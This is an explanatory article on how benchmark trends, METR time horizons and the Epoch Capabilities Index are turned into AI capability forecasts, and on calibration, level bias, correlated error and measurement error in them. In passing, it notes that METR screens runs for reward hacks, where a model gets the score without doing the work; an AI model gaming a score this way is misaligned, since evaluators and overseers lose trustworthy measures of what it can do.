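# Calibration and correlated error in forecasts of AI capabilities built from benchmark trends

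## How benchmark trends are turned into forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers and outside evaluators run new models on dozens of benchmarks, and newer models tend to score higher. Many of the best-known forecasts of AI capabilities extrapolate this trend. A forecaster fits a curve to past results and extends it to predict either the score at a future date or when models will reach a given score.

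Such forecasts also matter outside the field. The most famous trend chart comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit the chart with helping to start the push to slow AI development, whose advocates include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Nguyen and Fithian presume that the chart has also swayed investors.

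The route from test results to a dated prediction has five steps:

1. Models attempt tasks, and evaluators record the results.
2. Analysts put the results on a common scale.
3. They fit a curve to the scaled results against the models' release dates.
4. They extend the curve into the future.
5. They choose a threshold, such as "tasks that take a person a month", and turn the point where the curve crosses it into a date, with an interval around it.

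### Two scales that outlast a single benchmark

The first step is to test the model on a set of tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators place the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and launch six independent runs of every task, about a thousand runs in all. They then check for broken tasks and for reward hacks, where the model gets the score without doing the work. The process takes at least a week or two and produces a table of successes and failures.

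Percentage scores on a benchmark are hard to extrapolate over time because they stop at 0 and 100. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at each end. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the better model. Two far later models, o1 and o3, would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. A benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, and models now pass through the middle within a couple of years, sometimes within months. After that the benchmark is saturated. A forecaster who relies on one benchmark therefore has only a short piece of curve to work with, and that curve flattens near the maximum score even if models keep improving. Two groups have built longer scales to get around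 this.

METR measures a task's length by the time skilled professionals need to do it. It pays them to do the task and averages the times of the successful attempts, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable timings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with tasks that range from spotting the shell script among four file names (3 seconds) to writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) to speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips (8 hours). AIs fail more often as tasks get longer. For each AI, METR fits a curve of success probability against task length. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

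A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Time horizon estimates also depend on the task suite. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January and re-estimated 14 models, the values shifted somewhat, though most stayed within their earlier error bars.

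METR's newest figures come from a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the headline results from the news outlet The Information. It says the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have reached tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had to add much longer tasks to measure this, because it regarded anything above 16 hours as unreliable on its previous suite.

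The other scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, isn't anchored to human performance. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind it, borrowed the basic idea from chess, where players and puzzles both have Elo ratings. Each AI gets one number for its capability, each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, and the gap between the two predicts the score. The AI should score 50% if the numbers are equal, close to 100% if its number is far higher than the benchmark's, and close to zero if it is far lower.

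Benchmarks are joined into a single scale through models that have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose models A and B have both been tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one. B's results show how much harder the second benchmark is, so A and C can be placed on the same scale although they have no test in common. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. On their scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, with o1-mini about halfway between.

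The public index uses the same approach but rescales the scores to larger numbers. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later change to the statistics that gives better-founded error bars. The highest score so far is 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The model shares the top of the index with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

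A capability score of 174 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as the trade-off for combining so many benchmarks. A time horizon is much easier to interpret, but only for the kind of work in METR's suite, which is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The two scales largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85). Forecasters now routinely convert one into the other.

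### From a curve to a date

Neither scale has calendar time built into it. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating time horizons and are used only to plot them on a chart. Because the method doesn't force the steady growth on the chart, that growth is a real finding, but it also isn't guaranteed to continue.

To extend a trend, the forecaster must choose a curve. METR uses an exponential, in which the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which bends upwards ever more steeply. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Also, with data from only the rising half of the S, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The corresponding shape on Ho and colleagues' scale is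 a straight line, with the best models gaining about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The original METR forecast takes only simple arithmetic. In early 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the frontier time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at a month of human work, or 167 hours. That is 200 times as long as 50 minutes, or between seven and eight doublings. At seven months each, these take about four and a half years, so the horizon would reach a month in the second half of 2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031.

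Ho and colleagues instead chose a date and forecast the capability level. At 0.55 units a year, capability would rise by about 1.65 units in the three years to October 2028, equivalent to three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Converted into a time horizon, their projection is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval is already wide, and it is conditional on the trend continuing. They call the forecast naive because it leaves out what drives the trend. Growth in computing power might slow, or AI might start to speed up AI research.

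Some forecasters allow for this by judgement. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made that January, when the longest time horizon on record was about five hours. At the long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year, the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up, so she raised her central estimate to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

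### Order, level and confidence

A forecast like Cotra's can contain three separate claims. The first is about order, such as that one model will beat another, or that AI will be able to do week-long tasks before month-long ones. The second is about how high or how soon, such as 24 hours by December or month-long tasks in 2029. The third is about how sure the forecaster is, given as a probability or an interval. A forecaster can be right about any of these and wrong about the others, so each needs its own test. Below, a *case* is one thing being forecast, such as a model's score on a benchmark or the date at which a capability arrives.

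*Ranking accuracy* is how well a set of forecasts puts the cases in the right order, regardless of the values forecast. *Level bias* is an average error in one direction, either too high or too low. Epoch's figures provide a small example of both. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that their scores were 169 and 166 by 23 October. Using the earlier scores to predict the later ones would have ranked the two models correctly but placed both too low.

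A claim that one model ranks above another also has to specify the subject area. Lee found Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra, 167 to 164, on the software-engineering version of the index.

Level bias can be far larger than three points. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, including uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times, as large as the ordinary variation between people, would make every time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

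*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, about seven of them should happen. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is a 60% interval, so over many such forecasts about 60% of the outcomes should fall inside. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to rank events by how likely they are. For example, if three in ten new models set a record, a forecaster who gives every new model a 30% chance of setting one is perfectly calibrated, even without knowing which ones will.

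Forecasts have *correlated error* when they tend to miss in the same direction. For example, two forecasters might both assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, with one predicting when week-long tasks will arrive and the other predicting when month-long tasks will. If the time horizon doubles every four months instead, both dates will be too late. The doubling time is a *shared input*, which means that several forecasts use it and a mistake in it affects them all. The agreement between the two forecasters is therefore not evidence that either is right.

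Something similar may be happening in one of the most discussed forecasts of late 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates when AI companies will prefer to rely on automated researchers alone. It uses half a dozen methods, including a straight-line extrapolation of recent progress, a curve through staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and a calculation that starts from ECI scores. Nearly all the answers fall in 2027, and the latest is mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the biggest single influence on the authors was one METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The methods also draw on some other evidence, including Anthropic's own data on automation, but if METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are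 too early for the same reason.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the complaint more general, arguing that several famous forecasts built on METR's concept and data all greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared time horizons derived from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap is expected, since METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also found a gap when testing the two models at the top of the ECI on tasks from Epoch's daily business. Neither met the standard for an employee.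 Whatever its true size, the overstatement would affect every forecast that treats METR's scale as a measure of ordinary work, so averaging more of those forecasts would not reduce it.

When five forecasts give the same year but draw much of their evidence from the same few trends, their agreement justifies less confidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would.

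## Why a correct ranking can go with a biased level

A good ranking can also lead people to trust forecasts more than they should. Suppose a forecaster predicts that five models will score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80% on a new benchmark, and they score 35, 50, 65, 80 and 95%. The ranking is correct, but every forecast is 15 points too low.

Spearman's rank correlation is the usual measure of ranking accuracy for numerical outcomes. An analyst ranks the forecasts and the outcomes separately, from lowest to highest, and takes the correlation between the two lists of ranks. The result is −1 if the two orders are reversed, 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are the same, as they are for the forecaster above.

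For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counted as half. A forecaster who guesses gets about 0.5, and one who gives every event that happened a higher probability than every event that didn't gets 1.

Neither measure can detect a level bias, because both depend only on which of two forecasts is larger. A strictly increasing function preserves that order, so applying one to every forecast changes no rank or comparison. Such functions include adding 15 points to every score, halving every probability, moving every date back by two years and, as in ErnestScribbler's example, multiplying every time horizon by 2.3.

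The ordinary correlation coefficient, r, is almost as insensitive to bias in the level. It can change if g is nonlinear, but it stays the same if g only adds a constant or multiplies by a positive number. A high correlation between forecasts and outcomes is therefore no evidence that the level is right.

### Splitting the error into parts

The mean squared error does register the level. It is the average of the squared differences between forecasts f and outcomes y, and it splits into three parts:

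Mean squared error = (mean f − mean y)² + (s_f − r·s_y)² + (1 − r²)s_y²

Here s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes. The formula holds because the average square of any set of numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance. For the errors f − y, the squared mean is the first term, and the variance, s_f² + s_y² − 2r·s_f·s_y, rearranges into the other two.

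The first term is the squared level bias. The second is the error from a wrong spread, which is zero when s_f equals r·s_y. Since r is at most 1, good forecasts usually vary less than the outcomes do. A forecaster with weak information, for example, should stay close to the average. The third term comes from imperfect correlation, and shifting or stretching the forecasts cannot remove it.

The table compares three sets of forecasts for the same five outcomes of 35, 50, 65, 80 and 95%.

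| Forecasts (%) | Rank correlation | Squared bias | Wrong spread | Imperfect correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 1 | 225 | 0 | 0 | 225 |
| 50, 57.5, 65, 72.5, 80 | 1 | 0 | 112.5 | 0 | 112.5 |
| 50, 35, 65, 95, 80 | 0.8 | 0 | 18 | 162 | 180 |

The forecaster in the last row ranks two pairs of models in the wrong order but still has a smaller error than the forecaster in the first row, who ranks every model correctly.

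A calibration regression shows what correction the forecasts needed. It fits the line outcome = a + b × forecast, and for well-calibrated forecasts the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. The first row of the table has an intercept of 15 and a slope of 1, so adding 15 points to each forecast corrects it. The second row has a slope of 2 because its forecasts are half as far apart as the outcomes. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too far apart.

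The intercept alone does not measure average bias. In the last row it is 13, yet those forecasts have no average bias, because the average shortfall is a + (b − 1) × mean forecast, or 13 − 0.2 × 65 = 0. If the bias persists, analysts can use the fitted line to correct later forecasts (recalibration). For yes-or-no events, they usually fit the line to the log-odds instead, so that the corrected probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

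Probability forecasts have their own version of the mean squared error, the Brier score, which codes an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to split it. Put the events into groups that received the same forecast. Group k contains n_k of the N events, its forecast is f_k, and a share o_k of its events happened. The share that happened overall is o. Then:

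Brier score = Σ(n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ(n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term, reliability, is the average squared gap between stated and actual frequencies, so a high value is bad despite the name. The second, resolution, is larger the more the groups differ in how often their events happened. Higher resolution improves the Brier score by lowering it. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen.

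Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 20% chance and four happen, then gives ten others a 60% chance and eight happen. Reliability is 0.04, resolution is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.24. Someone who gave all twenty events a 60% chance would have scored the same. The forecaster can tell more likely events from less likely ones, but the bias of 20 percentage points cancels the benefit to the score. Adding 20 points to every forecast lowers the Brier score to 0.20 and leaves the AUC at 0.71.

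### Which decisions need the level

Some decisions depend only on the ranking. If an evaluator has time to test two of the five models in depth and wants the strongest, they can still pick the right two using the forecasts that were 15 points too low. The ranking is also enough to choose which benchmark to replace first, or which of several equally expensive defences to build first.

Applying a threshold requires an accurate level. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores above 60%. The same forecasts put two models above that score, when in fact three exceed it. Similarly, if a defence takes two years to build, the builder needs to know whether the threat it addresses is more than two years away. Knowing only that this threat will arrive before some other threat doesn't help much.

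Setting priorities can also depend on levels when the options differ in cost. Whether to spend ten times as much on the most likely threat as on the next one depends on how much more likely it is, and on whether either is likely enough to justify the expense.

### Order and level in simulated worlds

With real events, it is hard to tell how much of a forecast's error comes from the order and how much from the level. History runs only once, so nobody learns whether an event that happened had a 5% chance or a 50% chance. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking AI models to forecast events in simulated cities, civilisations and epidemics. The experiment can show how forecasts get the ranking right but the level wrong, though it cannot show how biased forecasts of AI progress are, because its forecasts are not about AI.

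The researchers ran each world up to a chosen moment, wrote a report on its state, and asked 24 AI models what would happen next. They then replayed the world from that moment, usually 1,000 times, with different random numbers. If a fire broke out in 30 of 1,000 replays, its true probability was about 3%.

The models' combined score across the three simulators had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their general capability, as measured by the ECI. But in Micropolis, an open-source version of the game SimCity, all 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events on average. On 940 questions about events with a true probability of at most 5%, the true average was 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30%. The more capable models overestimated less, but none did better than a constant forecast of 5%, which was chosen using knowledge of the range of the answers.

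Part of this overestimate arises because the researchers selected the rare events by their true probability, which the forecasters couldn't see. Suppose a report fits two cities equally well, one with a 1% chance of disaster and one with a 19% chance. The best forecast for both is 10%. If the test includes only rare events, only the first city is included, and the 10% forecast looks far too high.

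Lee and colleagues discuss this problem for their second simulator, the strategy game FreeCiv. For rare events in the game, the models' forecasts averaged 21%, while the true figure was 2%. A simple baseline that used the average probability of matching questions in other games gave 17%, so much of the gap could arise without any fault specific to the models.

Another test in Micropolis does isolate a real error in level. Eight models answered the same questions about five cities, with different numbers of questions in each prompt. Their forecasts for rare events were too high by an average of 15.1 percentage points with one question per prompt, 9.6 with four, and 7.2 with fifty. The correlation between forecasts and true probabilities stayed between 0.60 and 0.65. Since the questions were the same, about half of the original bias depended on how many of them were in each prompt.

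Part of the difference between asking one and two questions per prompt came from the example used to show the answer format. The example was 0.65, and GPT-5 Mini gave exactly that number on about a quarter of the single-question prompts. Leaving those answers out reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

The FreeCiv results most closely match the distinction between order and level. On questions about whether one civilisation would exceed another, for example in population, the forecasts had no average bias and their highest correlation with the truth (0.48). On questions about whether an event would happen or a quantity would reach a threshold, the same models' forecasts were 21 to 26 points too low. A plausible reason is that the models underestimated how much civilisations grow. That error largely cancels in a comparison because it affects both sides, but it directly lowers a forecast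 about reaching a threshold.

Across all 750 FreeCiv questions with true probabilities between 5 and 95%, the average squared error was 0.141. Squared bias accounted for 0.041 of this, or 29%. By the earlier formula, roughly 0.03 of the rest came from wrong spread and 0.07 from imperfect correlation. The forecasts of more capable models followed the true probabilities more closely (rank correlation 0.72), but their average bias was no smaller. When Lee and colleagues reweighted the questions to resemble the larger pool they came from, the share of bias fell to 21% and the rank correlation fell to 0.47.

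Bias can also be mistaken for skill, because a forecaster who habitually says "unlikely" looks good on any set of questions where most of the answers turn out to be no. The FreeCiv models that generally gave low probabilities did well on rare events and badly on questions in the middle range. The models' rankings on these two kinds of questions had a correlation of −0.70.

The tendency to underestimate growth also appeared outside the games. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time. They did so 56% of the time in FreeCiv, 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in historical data on US measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, at 20 weeks. All 28 models tested on the measles data erred in the same direction. An earlier version of the benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim*, used only FreeCiv. Still, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) caution that it is no substitute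 for tests on real events, since the game's worlds are simplified.

### Whether capability scales have equal steps

A bias of 15 points has a definite size on a benchmark's own scale, but it is harder to say how much capability it represents. There is a serious case that benchmarks mostly just rank models, as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness. Topaz is 8 on that scale, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but by direct measurement the step from corundum to diamond is several times as large as the step from topaz to corundum. Similarly, going from 40 to 50% on a benchmark may take a larger or smaller improvement in capability than going from 80 to 90%.

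A benchmark score reflects skill at a certain kind of test question, and that skill reflects the ability the forecaster cares about, such as doing a programmer's job. As long as all three generally rise together, a higher score still suggests a better model. But equal steps in the score would correspond to equal steps in useful ability only if both relationships were close to linear, and there is no general reason to expect that.

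Combining many benchmarks doesn't by itself solve the problem. Ho and colleagues model an AI's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is the logistic function, a particular S-shaped curve. With α = 1, the logistic function makes a rise from 50 to 73% and a rise from 73 to 88% each equal to one unit of capability.

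Another analyst could replace C with an increasing function of it, such as e^C, and reshape each benchmark's curve to match. The new model would predict the same scores, but capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 would become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so progress that was steady on the original scale would accelerate on the new one. Ho and colleagues can settle on one spacing between capability levels because they assume that all benchmarks share the same curve, apart from its position and steepness.

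The choice of scale can reverse the direction of a bias. The formula e^(3.69C − 4.58) converts a capability score C into a time horizon in minutes. Suppose one forecast is 0.3 units too high for an AI at GPT-4's level (1.60) and another is 0.2 units too low for an AI at GPT-5's level (2.65). On the capability scale, the forecasts are slightly too high on average. In minutes, the first is about 8 too high and the second about 95 too low, so the forecasts are much too low on average. On both scales, the forecasts rank the two AIs correctly.

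Another worry is that benchmark designers aim their tests at the differences between current models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in 2024, at about the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics and reasoning. If those benchmarks separate the newer models more sharply, they could account for part of a faster rise in the index. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier trend steepened in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The steepness term α should allow for sharper tests, but only if the assumed curve is right. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations also gave false alarms in 38% of simulated cases with steady progress.

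Some evidence supports the spacing of the capability scores. Frontier capability follows a straight-line trend, which the method doesn't build in. Ho and colleagues also estimated their conversion to time horizons from about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Because the conversion is a straight line between capability and the logarithm of human working time, this result is evidence about the spacing of the models as well as their order. It doesn't show that either scale has equal steps of ability, since the time-horizon scale may be uneven too.

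A scale can be useful for forecasting without meeting that standard. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, their forecast for the following year was only slightly too low, even though they had deliberately chosen a cutoff just before reasoning models became the most capable. A forecaster needs a scale on which progress is regular enough to extend and whose later values anyone can look up.

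The objection is therefore strongest against claims about amounts of capability, such as "AI is improving twice as fast" or "this model is 10% more capable". The second claim has no meaning on the ECI, because the index's zero point and unit size are conventions. GPT-5, for example, scores 2.65 on the original scale and 150 on the public one. The objection is much weaker against a forecast that the best model will reach a certain ECI score by a certain date. That forecast has a definite error, as long as the forecaster says in advance which version of the index counts.

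## Errors in the measured level of capability

A trend forecast starts from measurements of current AIs, so any error in those measurements carries over into the forecast. The newest AIs matter most because the extrapolation begins with them, but their time horizons are the hardest to measure. In March 2026, METR's estimate for the leading AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even this wide interval leaves out several errors that push many AIs' estimates in the same direction.

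### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's suite at the time had about 230 tasks in about 80 families, which are groups of up to 20 similar tasks. Each task has a length t, the time a skilled person takes to complete it. Each AI attempted each task typically eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, sets out the calculation in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). It assumes that an AI completes a task of length t with probability

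p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Two numbers describe each AI: h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the AI's actual results most likely. In practice, this means maximising the sum, over all tasks, of

w × [S log p(t) + (1 − S) log(1 − p(t))]

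where S is the share of attempts that succeeded. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family, which stops large families from dominating. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Solving p(t) = q gives the horizon for any success rate q:

- q horizon = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)
- 50% horizon = h
- 80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

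The 80% horizon is therefore calculated from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon, not measured separately. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the method, notes in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that an AI's 80% horizon can fall when it does better on the hardest tasks. The extra successes flatten the fitted curve, which lowers it at the easy end.

### What the confidence interval covers

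METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly resampling the existing data. For each AI, a program draws task families at random until it has as many as the suite contains. It can draw the same family more than once, so any particular family is missing from about 37% of the samples. It draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, then recalculates the weights and fits the curve again. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

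The program draws whole families of tasks first because models tend to succeed or fail on similar tasks together. Treating all 230 tasks as unrelated would make the interval too narrow.

The bootstrap shows how much the estimate might have differed if METR had built other tasks of the same general kind. The possible difference is large when the suite has few long tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

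An error that is the same in every sample doesn't widen the interval. Suppose all the human times are 25% too long. The formula depends only on the difference between log h and log t, so multiplying every t by 1.25 multiplies h by 1.25 and leaves β unchanged. Every sample then gives a horizon 25% too long. The whole interval moves up with the estimate, so readers can't detect the error from the interval.

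Kwa lists several choices about human times that could have this effect, and estimates that different conventions could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25:

- METR combines several people's times with the geometric mean. The ordinary average would be about 25% higher.
- METR leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Treating a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would make the tasks longer.
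- METR's testers are skilled professionals, but top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Using their times would make the tasks shorter.

A mistake in METR's fitting formula caused a shared error. Until 3 March 2026, the formula included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%. The bootstrap did not reveal the error because it used the same formula in every sample.

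The choice of tasks is a harder problem. According to Kwa, METR mostly builds tasks that AIs can't do yet but might be able to do in a year or two, which could bias the selection. The tasks also need automatic grading, and AI companies train their models on automatically graded tasks. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build tasks that are more realistic than those the companies train on, which Kwa considers difficult. The bootstrap only resamples tasks that METR built, so it can't show how AIs would do on work that METR left out.

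Results from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added tasks that require judgement, suggest that this matters. In one task, AIs designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, AIs did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

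Many of these errors partly cancel when METR compares two AIs, because both attempt the same tasks. Kwa says the error bars on such comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those on the levels. The levels are still very uncertain. METR originally estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### How far the estimate can move

Barry tried to measure the main sources of error, concentrating on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the limit of the task suite. The table gives the approximate size of each.

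| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Also large |
| Shape of the success curve | Other curves lower it by up to 35% for recent AIs | Other curves raise it by up to 100% |
| Tasks that are public | Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6 by 40%; most other AIs change by 5–10% | Excluding them lowers it for most recent AIs |
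| Noise in human times | Correction might lower it by about 30% for the leading AIs (0–60% is possible) | Correction might raise it by about 20% (0–50% is possible) |

Barry considers the choice of tasks the most important source of error. It is also the only source in the table that METR's interval is designed to cover.

The curve's shape matters because AIs occasionally fail very easy tasks. If an AI fails a task on which the curve gives it a 99.9% chance of success, the penalty in the fit is ten times as large as for failing a task with a 50% chance. A few such failures therefore make the fitted curve flatter. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, where failures would keep the curve low, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

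A model's estimated 50% time horizon can fall even when its results are strictly better. Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then tried about ten other ways to fit the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and a simple rolling average. Estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and 2 for its 80% horizon. Barry compared the methods by hiding one task family at a time and predicting the AIs' results on it. The most accurate method, a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI, gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours, so the official estimate of 12 hours was probably too high even before any other correction.

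AIs may also have seen solutions to the suite's public tasks, about 15% of the total, in training. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%.

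Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this kind. Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine. If so, the 40% drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result for an AI near the limit of what the suite can measure.

The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. The guesses matter most for long tasks, because METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the suite that take eight hours or more.

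Noise in the recorded task times makes the leading AIs look more capable than they are. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. An AI that completes a task recorded as 20 hours gets credit for 20 hours even if the task really takes 10. The bootstrap doesn't remove this bias, because every sample contains equally noisy times.

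Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one capped all task lengths at eight hours, and this lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by 10–15%. The other, called SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), takes advantage of the fact that an analyst can't remove noise from the data but can add more:

1. Barry multiplied the human times by random factors, whose variance was λ times the estimated variance of the noise already there. For each value of λ, Barry made 200 new datasets and recalculated the time horizons.
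2. Barry fitted the curve e^(kλ) to the ratio between the new horizons and the original one.
3. Setting λ to −1 extends this curve back to the point where there would be no noise, so the corrected horizon is the original multiplied by e^(−k).

The correction lowered the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It is very uncertain because it extends the curve into a region without data. When the simulations added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%.

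After the correction, four versions of the curve that had disagreed substantially all gave estimates between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The common-slope curve changed least, by 6%. Since it was also the most accurate curve on hidden families, a figure of about eight hours is easier to defend than 12.

The reductions can also combine. With only private tasks and a correction for noise, METR's usual curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half of the original estimate and almost exactly at the bottom of METR's interval. Barry is right that most reasonable choices stay inside the interval, but nearly all of them lower the estimate, so this is weak reassurance about the level. Noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so the bias mostly affects the most recent AIs, which forecasts start from.

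### The dispute over 80% horizons

A larger error seemed possible at 80% success. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reanalysed METR's data using an item response model, a statistical model developed for educational tests that estimates the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each task together. In Moss's version, longer tasks are harder on average, but tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. A sizeable share of tasks were as hard for AIs as typical tasks 22 times as long.

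When task difficulty varies, an 80% horizon can mean two things. The *typical* horizon is the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task picked at random.

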